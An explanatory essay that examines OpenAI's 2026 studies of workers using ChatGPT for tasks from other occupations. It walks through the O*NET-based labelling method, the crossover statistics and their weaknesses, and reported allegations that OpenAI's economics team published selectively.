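# OpenAI's 2026 study of how workers take up new activities with AI

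## What OpenAI published and the idea of a job as a set of tasks

OpenAI's Economic Research team published *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* on 16 September 2026. The study is about people who use ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, for work that traditionally belongs to another occupation. The team wanted to find out how workers use AI for these tasks and which ones they come back to.

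The September report is the second in a series called *Work at the Frontier*. In the first, published in July, Chin and Richmond (2026) took a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users and found that 16.8 percent concerned tasks historically associated with some other occupation. The rest concerned the users' own occupations or work that most occupations share, such as writing emails. Counting messages could not show whether anyone returned to a task after the first attempt, so the September report looks at use over time. A later study in the series, on freelance work, followed on 10 November.

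In a post about its research, the team credits the series to "Alex and Caroline". Alex Martin Richmond is an economist at OpenAI. OpenAI describes Caroline Chin as a visiting researcher at the company and a doctoral candidate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

OpenAI's team analysed more than 1.5 million work-related messages that US users sent between April and July 2026, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press in *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), an article on the portal ifeng (凤凰网). The team identified users' occupations from the role or department they had entered when signing up for ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's workplace product, and compared each occupation with the content of the messages.

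One of the study's two claims is that people ask differently when a task is outside their own job. Jiemian News reports in *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, that users asked less often for explanations, instructions or a particular format on such tasks, and more often supplied background and asked for checks. OpenAI says these workers "borrow expertise": they describe a fault in a website and want it fixed, instead of asking how web repair works, as someone who wanted to learn it would. This interpretation is plausible, though a person who already knows the task might write in much the same way.

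OpenAI also claims that some of these borrowed tasks become recurring. It followed roughly 6,200 workers for four months, during which cross-occupation tasks they had already tried rose from 13.1 to 25.9 percent of their AI work, according to Cailian Press on 凤凰网. OpenAI concludes that if such activities turn into regular responsibilities, "jobs could broaden even while their titles stay the same."

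### A job as a bundle of tasks

The conclusion depends on thinking of a job as a set of tasks. For example, a marketing manager at a small furniture shop writes promotional copy, plans campaigns, puts together the newsletter and reports on each campaign's sales. When the order form on the shop's website breaks, she emails a developer and waits. Economists would describe her occupation as the set of tasks she does, and the developer's as a different set that includes web repair.

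Now suppose she pastes the error message into ChatGPT and fixes the form herself. Her bundle has gained an activity, and the developer does slightly less of it. Both keep their titles, so a statistician who counts marketers and developers would see no change. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), the web page for the July report, includes a similar example of a marketer who troubleshoots a website without waiting for a developer.

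Chin and Richmond trace the approach to Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who looked at the tasks inside jobs to understand why computers affected some occupations differently from others. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) then emphasised that technology moves existing tasks from people to machines and also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. On either account, asking whether a machine can "do" an occupation is too coarse a question, because it may do some of the tasks and not others.

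*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that the tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labour market, while the tasks that complement it tend to gain value. If ChatGPT does most of the work of fixing the form, that skill is no longer scarce, and the marketing manager might take on the task without a raise. Knowing whether the fix has exposed customers' card details could become worth more.

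Most studies of AI and work start from a fixed list of tasks for each occupation and assess which of them a model could perform. Chin and Richmond think this approach misses changes to the jobs themselves. Citing Gans (2026), they argue that when automation changes what an activity costs, a firm may split a job into narrower specialisms or fold several activities into a broader role. Similar changes have happened before. Atalay, Phongthiengtham, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2020) found that a substantial share of the long-run change in what people do at work took place within job titles, rather than only through some occupations growing while others shrank.

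Researchers usually detect such change late because they work from job advertisements, titles and employment records, which employers revise after the new arrangement has settled. Chat records come from an earlier stage, when workers are still finding out what is possible and before anyone has rewritten their job descriptions. This is the main attraction of OpenAI's data, but the data need careful reading because plenty of what people try out at work comes to nothing.

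### Trying a task, repeating it and being responsible for it

Suppose the marketing manager asks ChatGPT about the broken form once, in April. She has tried a task from another occupation. When the form breaks again in June and she goes back to ChatGPT, she is repeating the task. She becomes responsible for it later, when other people start to count on her. The shop stops calling the developer, faults go to her by default, and she has to explain if a weekend's orders vanish. Her employer might reflect this in her job description or pay, or it might just become what everybody expects.

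These are different facts about her, and they need different evidence. One message is enough to establish that she sought help, but not that she acted on the answer. Chin and Richmond say in the July report that they did not observe whether a user made use of the output, how good it was, how much time it saved, whether the user could have managed without AI, or whether a specialist checked it. To establish repetition, researchers have to follow the same person from month to month, as the team did for September. A chat log shows almost nothing about responsibility, which depends on what her manager has told her and what her colleagues have stopped doing.

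In July the two economists left open whether repeated AI use outside one's occupation would lead to lasting changes in job responsibilities. The September data provide evidence about repeated use, but OpenAI's own text still treats the link to changed responsibilities as an "if". Some of the wording around it is looser. The September page introduces the research as showing which new tasks workers "build into their workflow", although the team measured each task's share of AI use, not its share of the job. If the marketing manager writes her copy unaided and opens ChatGPT mainly for work she doesn't know how to do, website repairs could fill half her chat history but take only ten minutes of her week.

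A job that was always broad can also look in the data like one that is broadening, because the worker may have had the responsibility before sending a message about it. Chin and Richmond caution that their July results do not show how the same people would have divided up their work without AI. In a shop with four employees, the marketing manager may have looked after the website for years. OpenAI draws its occupational boundaries from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their activities, which places web repair outside marketing. Her question about the form would therefore count as crossing a boundary, and her return in June as a new habit taking hold, even though she had only changed where she went for help.

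When the work really is new to the person doing it, formal responsibilities may not change until much later. The Irish Times' *That's not your job* (2026) describes workplaces where people have begun using AI to do parts of one another's jobs, mostly not because managers had reassigned the work. The columnist warns that specialists may eventually have to fix the mistakes. So the marketing manager could be fixing the form every month while the developer is still formally responsible for it and the owner still sees the developer as the person to blame when it fails.

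Employers have reasons to keep it that way for some kinds of work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, a framework from April 2026, argued that an occupation can survive even if AI can perform many of its tasks, partly because institutions require a human to be accountable. The same reasoning applies to a task that a colleague picks up. A firm may let a salesperson draft a contract clause with ChatGPT and still require a lawyer to approve it. For Chin and Richmond, the question for firms and policymakers is who is "prepared, permitted, and paid" to perform the new mixtures of work. Chat records provide little evidence about whether workers are prepared for this work, and none about whether they are permitted or paid to do it.

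### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI was studying the use of its own product. A worker who returns every month with the same unfamiliar task is a hint to labour economists that a job is changing, but she is also a customer the company has kept. A finding that AI widens people's jobs is also more comfortable for an AI developer than a finding that it removes them. This does not make the figures wrong, but it does make independent checking valuable, and little is possible. For the July report, the team had ChatGPT classify the messages and, Chin and Richmond write, never read the underlying text. Because the messages are kept private to protect users, an outside economist cannot draw a sample and test the labels.

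Critics of the team have complained more about what it chooses to publish than about its numbers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026) cites a January 2026 Financial Times report that the economics department had been criticized for selective research and for publishing work that supports OpenAI's technology. WIRED had covered the complaint in more detail in December 2025. Four people told the magazine anonymously that the company had grown more guarded about research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, described in a farewell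 message a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes, citing WIRED, that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs and became known for political damage control. OpenAI filed the September report under Global Affairs on its website, but that is only a label, and the July report had a different one.

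The New York Times later published a longer list of allegations, reported by Jasmine Sun and summarised by Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter commentary from spring 2026. Sun's anonymous sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined several projects, including two directly about work, one on how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions and one on long-run economic forecasting. On the record, Lehane described the matter as a preference for applied over theoretical research. Saunders is sharply critical of OpenAI but grants that reasonable people could think it too early to make long-run forecasts about such a new technology.

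These allegations rest largely on unnamed sources. They also predate the September report, so they are not evidence that anyone shaped it. If the allegations are right, the concern is about studies that were never published. A natural follow-up to the finding that marketers now fix websites would be a study of what happened to the developers who used to fix them. The public has no way of knowing whether OpenAI would release that study if the results were bleak.

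In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the team describes how it works. It starts from the belief that AI is transformational, which is a strong premise for a group whose job is to measure whether that is so. It lists layoffs among its subjects, alongside growth and new work, and says its role is to "measure and inform, but not overclaim". It adds that, as "a small team within an AI lab", it cannot be the sole source of truth. The limits it has published are consistent with that role. Chin and Richmond call their July results descriptive and say they do not estimate AI's effect on employment or productivity. Jiemian News reports a similar statement in September, that the users do not represent the US workforce.

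OpenAI also lists three outside professors, from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, who work with the team part-time as economists in residence, and three visiting graduate students, including Chin. A separate programme, the Economic Research Exchange, has a first cohort of fourteen researchers or research teams, including economists at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale. OpenAI describes their projects as independent but also supports them, so this falls short of an outside audit. It does mean that more people have a professional reputation to lose if the work is poor.

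OpenAI released *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) on 26 October with a public data set covering 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries. Researchers can use it to compare countries or to track demand for programming help over time. They would need the records of individual users, which OpenAI holds, to find out whether a marketer who fixed a form in April came back to fix another in June.

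## How a ChatGPT message is assigned to an occupation

Several labelling steps, most of them automatic, determine whether a question about a broken web form counts as marketing or as someone else's work. Chin and Richmond explain these steps in an appendix to the July report. The September study again takes occupations from ChatGPT Business sign-ups and separates a person's own work from other people's. Cailian Press's article on 凤凰网 does not explain how OpenAI distinguished between occupations in that study, so the July appendix is the best guide to the details.

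### From a message to an activity

Chin and Richmond first assigned each user to one of eight groups based on the department or role the user had entered at sign-up: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing or sales. They excluded users who had not entered this information or whose entries did not match exactly one group. The messages came from a separate source, the same users' individual ChatGPT accounts.

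The marketing manager at the furniture shop would enter "Marketing". Say she has been describing her order page to ChatGPT on her individual account and then writes, "People press the button and nothing happens. Why?" On its own, this message could be about a lift. The model therefore reads it together with up to nine earlier messages from the same conversation, but labels only that message. To be eligible, the message must also come from a user who is in the United States, has a known occupation and is asking about work.

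The labels come from the Labor Department's O*NET database, which describes work at several levels of detail. The most detailed level consists of statements of what people in one particular occupation do. The official file, *Task Statements*, contains 18,796 of them. The next level up consists of detailed work activities, which several occupations can share and which number roughly 2,000, according to Bick and colleagues. The level above that consists of intermediate work activities, which are broader categories such as programming or developing marketing content. The 165 activities in the data that OpenAI released in October are intermediate work activities.

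The model first chooses one intermediate activity for the message, in this case something like resolving computer problems. It then chooses a detailed activity, either from that category or from the five other categories whose titles are closest in meaning. Searching the other categories can correct a poor first choice. If the model had put the broken form under website development, it could still reach the right detailed activity if the right category was among the five. For the form, the obvious choice is "troubleshoot issues with computer applications or systems", which appears often in the July results.

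*Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, also labelled chats by intermediate activity, but its researchers did not know the users' occupations. They could count how often people brought computer problems to the chatbot, but could not tell whether those people were marketers or technicians. OpenAI can look for boundary crossing only because it has the sign-up data.

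### Where one occupation ends

The next step is to decide which activities belong to marketing. Government statistics have no single occupation that corresponds to a marketing department, so Chin and Richmond match each of their groups to several detailed occupations in the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's coding system for jobs. They weight these occupations by employment, so one with 400,000 workers would get four times the weight of another in the same group with 100,000.

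Chin and Richmond then use O*NET's task ratings and its links between tasks and activities to find the detailed activities that go with those occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure AI agents on the software platform GitHub, explains that the ratings include an importance score on a five-point scale, averaged over the people surveyed. In the O*NET release used for that study, 17,951 of 18,797 tasks had a valid score. Chin and Richmond do not say what rating a task needs for its activity to count as part of an occupation.

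A list of direct links would be too strict by itself. If the database linked marketers to creating marketing materials but not to some near-synonym, a small difference in wording would become a difference between occupations. The July procedure therefore also admits activities that are close in meaning, and it measures closeness with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Geometrically, each list is an arrow, and the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

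cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. For (5, 0) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 20. Both arrows have length 5, so dividing by the product of their lengths gives a similarity of 20/25, or 0.80, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

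An activity falls within marketing's boundary if it has a direct link to marketing, or if its similarity to the closest activity on marketing's list is at least 0.80, the threshold Chin and Richmond chose. The comparison uses only the titles of the detailed activity and the intermediate activity above it, not the user's message. Two activities under the same intermediate heading share some text, which probably raises their similarity, so a boundary may expand more easily within a heading than across headings.

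Chin and Richmond list computer troubleshooting among the recurring cross-occupation tasks and give engineering as its closest occupation. The marketing manager's question about the form therefore counts as outside her occupation.

### Generic work and the final label

The first step is to check whether the activity is generic, in which case the message does not count as crossing. An activity is generic if it resembles work traditionally linked to a majority of the occupation groups. A request for help with an email to a landlord would probably be generic, whatever the user's job. Chin and Richmond do not say how many groups they used for the majority test. It was probably more than the eight they studied, since they mention that some messages matched healthcare, which is not one of the eight.

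The researchers also changed some assignments by hand. They classified some common activities as generic, including editing written materials and gathering information about goods and services. They moved others to a different occupation when it was clearly a better match, and set aside activities that fit no occupation.

These changes seem sensible, since hardly any office workers who edit a paragraph are moving into publishing. But they are judgements about very common activities, and Chin and Richmond publish neither the full list nor the results without it. If editing had stayed with one occupation, the study would have counted workers in every other occupation as crossing an occupational boundary whenever they edited a report. The generic category can also hide specialist work. A marketer who improves the wording of an advertisement is doing the core of her job, but her message counts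 as generic if the model labels it as editing. Bick and colleagues think measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities.

The message about the form counts as cross-occupation because troubleshooting is not generic, falls outside marketing's boundary, and belongs to another of the eight groups. The same message from someone in engineering would count as work within the occupation. If the activity had belonged to healthcare, Chin and Richmond would have excluded the message. Their results therefore cover movement among eight kinds of office work and leave out, for example, an HR officer who asks how to treat a colleague's burn.

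### What a different threshold would do

Some cases are much less clear. Once the form works, the marketing manager asks ChatGPT to rearrange the text and pictures around it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model labels this as updating website content, which the database links to engineering but not to marketing, and that the closest activity on marketing's list is creating marketing materials, with a similarity of 0.78. Her request would count as engineering work with a threshold of 0.80, but as part of her own job with a threshold of 0.75.

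Because the procedure compares activities rather than individual messages, the change would relabel every marketer's message about updating website content, not just hers. Reclassifying one popular activity just below the cutoff could visibly change a whole occupation's crossover share.

Lowering the threshold widens every boundary, so it should mostly reduce crossover. But it would also add activities to the sample that are currently too far from all eight occupations, and some of them would count as crossing. The size of the net effect is unknown. Chin and Richmond report results for 0.80 only and do not name the embedding model. The name matters because a score of 0.80 means different things in different models, some of which give high scores to almost any two short phrases about office work. OpenAI could publish the crossover share at 0.75 and 0.85 without revealing anything users wrote,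 and this would make it much easier to judge how solid the main result is.

### Two ways of counting

Occupations overlap, and Chin and Richmond handle this differently depending on the question. To measure how often people go outside their own occupation, they let an activity fall within several occupations' boundaries at once. A designer who makes a flyer is within her occupation if design's boundary includes that activity, even if marketing's does too.

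That rule does not help identify whose work turns up in other people's chats, which requires assigning each activity to one occupation. If the database links an activity directly to only one of the eight occupations, the activity goes to that occupation. If it has direct links to several, it goes to the one in which it has the largest weight. An activity with no direct link goes to the occupation with the closest match, again only if the similarity is at least 0.80.

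If creating marketing materials falls within the boundaries of both design and marketing but has more weight in marketing, the overlapping rule counts the designer's message about her flyer as within-occupation, while the single-home rule counts it as marketing work. The work that designers seem to take from other fields under the single-home rule therefore won't necessarily add up to the crossover share under the overlapping rule.

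Assigning an activity to a single occupation can also give slightly odd results. Communicating with government agencies is assigned to legal occupations, although finance staff write to tax offices too. Chin and Richmond warn that the match shows which occupation's listed tasks an activity resembles most. It does not show that a lawyer used to write those letters, or that anyone handed them over.

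### Whose messages are in the sample

The study takes workers' roles from one account and their messages from another, which creates a problem that Chin and Richmond do not discuss. A marketer with a ChatGPT Business account has good reason to use it for her main job. If she does, much of her ordinary marketing work is missing from the July sample, and her individual account contains the work she preferred to do elsewhere, such as a spreadsheet for a charity or the bookkeeping for the pottery she sells at weekends. The filter for work-related messages should remove her holiday plans, but it cannot separate messages by job. A question about pottery income would look like a marketer crossing into finance, even though she has done her own bookkeeping for years.

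Both effects would make crossover look more common than it is in people's main jobs. Their size depends on how people divide their work between the two accounts, and Chin and Richmond publish nothing about that. Cailian Press, in its article on 凤凰网, does not specify which kind of account the September messages came from.

The role may also be wrong, because users enter it when they sign up and may have changed jobs since. If a data analyst in a marketing department enters only her department, the study classifies her as a marketer and may count some of the analysis she was hired to do as crossing. The study also drops anyone without a single clear group. This keeps the categories distinct, but it probably removes people who run both sales and marketing, whose jobs are the clearest examples of broad roles and who may be especially common in small firms.

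Another reason large organisations are missing is that many of them buy ChatGPT Enterprise, a separate product. Chin and Richmond say that their estimates should not be applied to its users. OpenAI studies those customers separately, in *How enterprises put AI to work* and an accompanying working paper on how adoption grows across companies, roles and levels of seniority. The Business sample does not show whether crossover is less common in big companies, where a marketer with a broken form can call a web team, or more common, because a company that connects ChatGPT to its own data and tools makes unfamiliar work easier to attempt.

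The study also covers only users in eight groups, which don't include nurses, teachers, electricians or shop assistants. Much of the work in these large occupations happens away from a screen, and a marketer's experience is a poor guide to that of the people who do it.

### How labelling errors affect the result

Each message gets one label, for its main activity. If the marketing manager asks ChatGPT to fix the form and write a friendlier thank-you note for customers, one of the two requests is left out of the data. Either one could be dropped, so this doesn't necessarily raise or lower crossover. Counting messages rather than tasks is more likely to distort the result. Finding a fault may take fifteen messages because the first few suggestions fail, while a paragraph of advertising copy takes two. If people need more attempts at work they don't know well, that work will make up a larger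 share of messages than of tasks. Chin and Richmond also calculate shares over messages, not people, so users who send more messages count for more.

The model will also get some labels wrong, and random mistakes do not cancel out, because a random label is more likely to fall outside a worker's own occupation than inside it. Suppose marketers send 100 occupation-specific messages, 80 about marketing and 20 about other fields, and the model mislabels one in ten, spreading its mistakes evenly over the eight groups. Eight of the marketing messages get a wrong label, and seven of those end up outside marketing. Only two of the other messages get a wrong label, and each has a one in eight chance of ending up in marketing. The measured crossover would be about 27 percent instead of the true 20 percent.

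Real mistakes are milder than this, since a model is more likely to confuse two similar marketing activities than to mistake an advertisement for a contract. The similarity rule also keeps some of those smaller errors from affecting the results. Still, the model's accuracy matters because of the direction of the bias, and Chin and Richmond give no figure for it. They never read the messages, so they could not check the labels themselves. They had AI-generated summaries of at least one category, promotional materials, which included requests for advertisements, flyers and product sheets. The summaries make that category look reasonable, but a model wrote them, and they would not cover promotional messages that had been given a different label. OpenAI could test the labels while protecting privacy by paying volunteers to write realistic work messages and having people label those.

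### Duties missing from the official list

Even a perfect model would be comparing messages with O*NET's imperfect descriptions of jobs. For each task, O*NET records the number of respondents and the date of the information. One engineering entry, about collecting data by observing work, lists 20 respondents and the date August 2024. Such a survey can miss duties that vary between employers or that have appeared since.

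In November 2026, economists and computer scientists published *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to find out how much is missing. They built new task lists for six occupations by interviewing the people who do the work. As Market Business News explains, they used an interview system to collect descriptions of everyday work, and software to standardise the answers and combine them into statements about each occupation. The 132 interviews produced 2,726 reports of tasks, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. Another 318 workers rated the statements for relevance and importance.

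Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in the official database and another 58 refined existing descriptions. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that analysts at the centre that develops the database accepted all 202. They accepted them for the research, and Market Business News points out that this does not mean the statements are now in the public version.

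Wang and colleagues tested the new lists on reports from workers whose interviews they had not used to build them. The new lists covered 89 percent of the tasks these workers reported, compared with 79 percent for the official list. So about a fifth of the reported tasks were missing from the database that OpenAI uses as its baseline.

That gap may partly reflect the method. If the same system collected and standardised the test reports, their wording would be closer to the new lists than to the government's list. The difference was much smaller in a comparison with employers' job advertisements, which come from outside the project. According to EconoTimes, the new lists matched 72.5 percent of the activities in the advertisements, and the government's list matched 70.2 percent. The difference may also be smaller there because employers rarely advertise the extra duties that workers mention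 in interviews. Both explanations could be true, and they are hard to separate with an average of 22 interviews per occupation.

Such a gap affects the OpenAI studies if the marketing manager has always looked after the shop's website but the official list leaves that duty out. Even if the model labels her question about the form correctly, the procedure will count it as cross-occupation. Missing duties can only lead the procedure to overcount cross-occupation messages, because they make work she already did look new.

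Wang and colleagues' finding does not mean that a fifth of OpenAI's labels are mistaken, because they looked for missing task statements, whereas Chin and Richmond use detailed activities, which are broader. A missing statement about writing captions for product videos doesn't cause an error if another statement already links marketers to creating marketing materials. The similarity rule prevents errors in some of the remaining cases. Errors occur when a real duty is unlike everything on the occupation's list, as web repair is for a marketer. These cases also look like the most striking examples of AI expanding a job.

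The official list may also include outdated tasks. The new lists matched only 75 percent of the official list's 118 entries for the six occupations, EconoTimes reports. Interviewees may have forgotten to mention some of the unmatched tasks, but others may be work that people in those jobs no longer do. If a worker took up one of these outdated tasks with ChatGPT, the procedure would count it as part of her occupation and miss a real change. The TaskNet results do not show whether this error or the opposite one is more common among ChatGPT messages.

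Chin and Richmond expect the database to match real jobs less closely as AI changes who does what. The TaskNet interviews suggest that much of the mismatch already existed. In a research post cited by EconoTimes, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI, attributes five new or reshaped tasks to AI adoption, including designing prompts, evaluating AI systems and reviewing legal material written by AI. If five is close to the full number, most of the 79 missing duties are unrelated to AI, and a worker who uses ChatGPT for one of them may be doing something she already did before ChatGPT existed.

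## What workers ask for outside their own occupation

Chin and Richmond report that 16.8 percent of work-related messages in the July sample concerned tasks from an occupation other than the sender's. Another 21.8 percent concerned the sender's own occupation, and 61.5 percent were generic, such as requests for help with an email or a meeting schedule. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

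They also give a much larger figure for crossover, 43.5 percent. To get it, they leave out the generic messages and divide the cross-occupation messages by what remains:

16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8) = 16.8 / 38.6 = 43.5 percent

About one in six of the messages people send ChatGPT at work involves another occupation's tasks. The share rises to nearly half when only messages about specialist work are counted. Publicity for the study has favoured the larger figure. A heading on OpenAI's July web page says that "nearly half of occupation-specific AI use" crosses job boundaries, and a reader who skips the words "occupation-specific" will take this as a share of all ChatGPT use at work.

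The larger figure also depends more on which messages the researchers treat as generic. If they had counted 50 of those 615 generic messages as cross-occupation, the 43.5 percent would have risen to 50 percent.

### Differences between occupations

Excluding generic messages, customer experience workers have the highest crossover share, at 77 percent, followed by designers at 75 percent, human resources workers at 69, legal workers at 56 and marketers at 53. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the lowest shares are 40 percent for both sales and finance and 28 percent for engineering.

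A high crossover share can come from sending few messages about one's own work, rather than many about other occupations' tasks. Suppose a customer experience worker and an engineer each send ten messages about other occupations' tasks. If the first sends three messages about her own work and the second sends 26 about his, their crossover shares are 77 and 28 percent, even though they sent the same number of messages about outside tasks. This may well account for some of the gap between occupations, since engineers can do much of their core work, writing code, in a chat window, while designers do much of theirs in drawing and layout software. Chin and Richmond publish shares but not the number of messages per person, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this.

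Two other figures in the July report look incompatible. Chin and Richmond write that between 11 and 30 percent of messages involve crossover across the eight groups, but later give 35.2 percent for designers. Both figures appear to be shares of all work-related messages, so the generic category cannot explain the difference.

The likely explanation is that Chin and Richmond used the overlapping rule, which lets an activity belong to several occupations, for the range and the single-home rule for the designers' figure, though they do not say so. The single-home rule can only give the same figure or a higher one. An activity outside design's boundary has no link to design and no close match on its list, so it stays outside under the single-home rule. That rule also counts as outside the many activities within the boundary that have their home in another occupation.

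A rough calculation supports this. About 38.5 percent of all messages are not generic. Multiplying that by the lowest and highest occupational shares, 28 and 77 percent, gives 10.8 and 29.6 percent, almost exactly the range of 11 to 30. The following comparison applies the same calculation to the three occupations with a published single-home figure.

| Occupation | Overlapping boundaries (estimate) | Single home per activity (reported) |
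|---|---|---|
| Design | 29% | 35.2% |
| Marketing | 20% | 24.3% |
| Engineering | 11% | 18.5% |

The estimates assume that every group sends the average proportion of generic messages, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, the reported figure is higher in all three rows, as expected. According to the report's main text, the overall figure of 16.8 percent is based on overlapping boundaries, so the comparable figure for designers is roughly 29 percent, not 35.2 percent. One caption describes the single-home rule, although the main text says the chart above it shows overlapping boundaries.

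### The tasks that travel furthest

Outside their own occupation, workers most often ask for help with marketing and engineering. Marketing tasks make up an average of 8.9 percent of messages across the seven groups outside marketing. The equivalent figures are 7.4 percent for engineering and 1.7 percent for design. Excluding generic messages, between 28 and 29 percent of designers' messages are closest to marketing and 28 percent to engineering.

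Developing promotional materials is the most common marketing task among people outside marketing, at a quarter of their marketing-related messages. Creating marketing materials, which O*NET lists as a separate activity, adds another 9.3 percent, and marketing plans and strategies add 6.5 percent. Calculating financial data is among the three most common finance tasks in every group outside finance, and computer troubleshooting is among the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering.

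An activity can rank in the top three and still account for few messages. Troubleshooting makes up 6.1 percent of the engineering-related messages that non-engineers send. Since engineering tasks are about 7.4 percent of all their messages, troubleshooting comes to roughly one message in 220. By the same calculation, promotional materials come to about one in 45. Users like the marketing manager with the broken order form therefore exist but are not very common, and most of the engineering work that people bring to ChatGPT is spread over many other activities.

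Some common crossings are also close to the worker's usual job. Of the messages marketers send that belong to customer experience, 70.8 percent are about discussing goods or services with customers, which few marketers would consider someone else's job. A finance worker who asks about a software fault is much further from her usual work, but each of these messages counts as one crossing.

### Small and large workspaces

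If people turn to ChatGPT because they have no specialist to ask, crossover should be more common in small organisations. Chin and Richmond tested this by comparing ChatGPT Business workspaces by number of seats, or user places a firm has bought. They focused on the middle half of users by number of messages sent. In workspaces with two to five seats, 18.9 percent of these users' messages were cross-occupation, compared with 16.3 percent in workspaces with at least 101 seats.

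The gap is in the expected direction, but it is small and not consistent across users. Among the quarter of users who sent the most messages, crossover shows no steady trend with workspace size. Among the quarter who sent the fewest, it falls sharply, but the sample includes only 197 messages from those in the largest workspaces. With so few messages, chance could move the result by about five percentage points in either direction, twice the gap among typical users.

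Chin and Richmond suggest that heavy users may have settled into routines that look similar in any organisation, or may use their extra messages for their core work, such as revising the same code many times. Both explanations are possible, but the study didn't test them. Heavy users probably also send a large share of all messages, so a pattern that excludes them describes less of ChatGPT's use at work than the word "typical" suggests.

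The researchers did not adjust the comparison between large and small workspaces for their mix of occupations, and a difference in that mix could produce the gap by itself. Crossover ranges from about 11 percent of messages in the lowest occupational group to 30 percent in the highest. If engineering's share of messages were 14 points higher in large workspaces than in small ones, and customer experience's share 14 points lower, the crossover share in large workspaces would be about 2.6 points lower even if people in each occupation behaved the same way in both. Seats are also an imperfect measure of size, because a firm with 500 employees may buy only five seats.

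Even a solid difference would not show that people in small firms had taken on new work, because they may always have covered for missing specialists. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* reports that the researchers gave the same caution about their results as a whole. The wording on OpenAI's web page is less careful, saying the results suggest that "a substantial part of work-related ChatGPT use is from users expanding their role". That would require most of the activities outside users' own occupations to be new to them.

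### How people word their requests

For the September report, the team also looked at how people wrote their prompts. Prompts about cross-occupation tasks were on average 20 characters shorter than prompts about people's own work, according to Cailian Press on 凤凰网. In cross-occupation prompts, people more often included examples and background, and slightly more often asked ChatGPT to check something. They less often asked for an explanation, instructions or a particular format, Jiemian News reports.

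Twenty characters is about four English words. That would be a third of a 60-character question but only 1 percent of a prompt with 2,000 characters of pasted text, and neither news outlet reports the average prompt length. The outlets also don't report the percentages behind "more often" and "less often", or explain how the team identified background information and requests for checking. Most importantly, they don't mention any adjustment for the type of task.

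There are several possible reasons why these prompts are shorter even though they contain more background. Leaving out instructions about format saves words, and a few very long prompts in the other group, such as an engineer's pasted error logs, can raise that group's average.

Follow-up messages could have the same effect if the team measured each message separately, as it did in July. Suppose a marketer opens a conversation with a 300-character request and sends one 40-character correction. Her messages average 170 characters. If she opens another conversation with a request of the same length but needs three 40-character corrections because the first answers fail, the average drops to 105. She would seem to write more briefly about the second task, although she gave ChatGPT as much information at the start and typed more overall.

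### Borrowing expertise or learning a skill

OpenAI's July web page described occupations as "borrowing" tasks from other roles, meaning that O*NET lists those tasks under other occupations. In September the company contrasted borrowing expertise with learning a skill, which is a claim about what the user knows.

If the furniture shop's marketing manager has learned to repair the form, she can recognise a bad fix and manage without ChatGPT, but if she has only relied on ChatGPT to repair it, the shop depends on an answer that nobody there can judge. Chin and Richmond wrote in July that workers may need training to evaluate AI-assisted work outside their expertise. That advice is more urgent if workers usually rely on ChatGPT for these skills without learning them.

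Some of the September findings fit OpenAI's reading better than others. The drop in requests for a particular format perhaps fits best, because outsiders, unlike specialists, often don't know what the finished product should look like. More requests for checking also make sense from people who are unsure of themselves, but such requests can also come from people who have done the work on their own. A salesperson who works out a discount herself and asks ChatGPT to check the sum is using it as a reviewer, which is closer to practising a skill than to borrowing one.

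More seriously, different tasks call for different prompts, whoever writes them. A request to repair a fault needs to describe the fault but not specify a format, while a request for an advertisement may need a word limit. Within one occupation, workers' own tasks and their cross-occupation tasks differ by definition, so a simple comparison of the two can't separate the effect of working outside one's occupation from the effect of the task itself.

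An invented example shows how this could create the September pattern. Suppose everyone asks for an explanation in 30 percent of messages about software faults and 10 percent of messages about promotional copy, regardless of occupation. Now suppose that 70 percent of the own-occupation messages are about software faults and the rest about copy, while the proportions are reversed for cross-occupation messages, because marketing work travels so widely. The results would be:

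Own occupation: 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 percent

Cross-occupation: 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 percent

Workers would ask for explanations a third less often in cross-occupation messages, even if outsiders and specialists with the same task wrote in exactly the same way.

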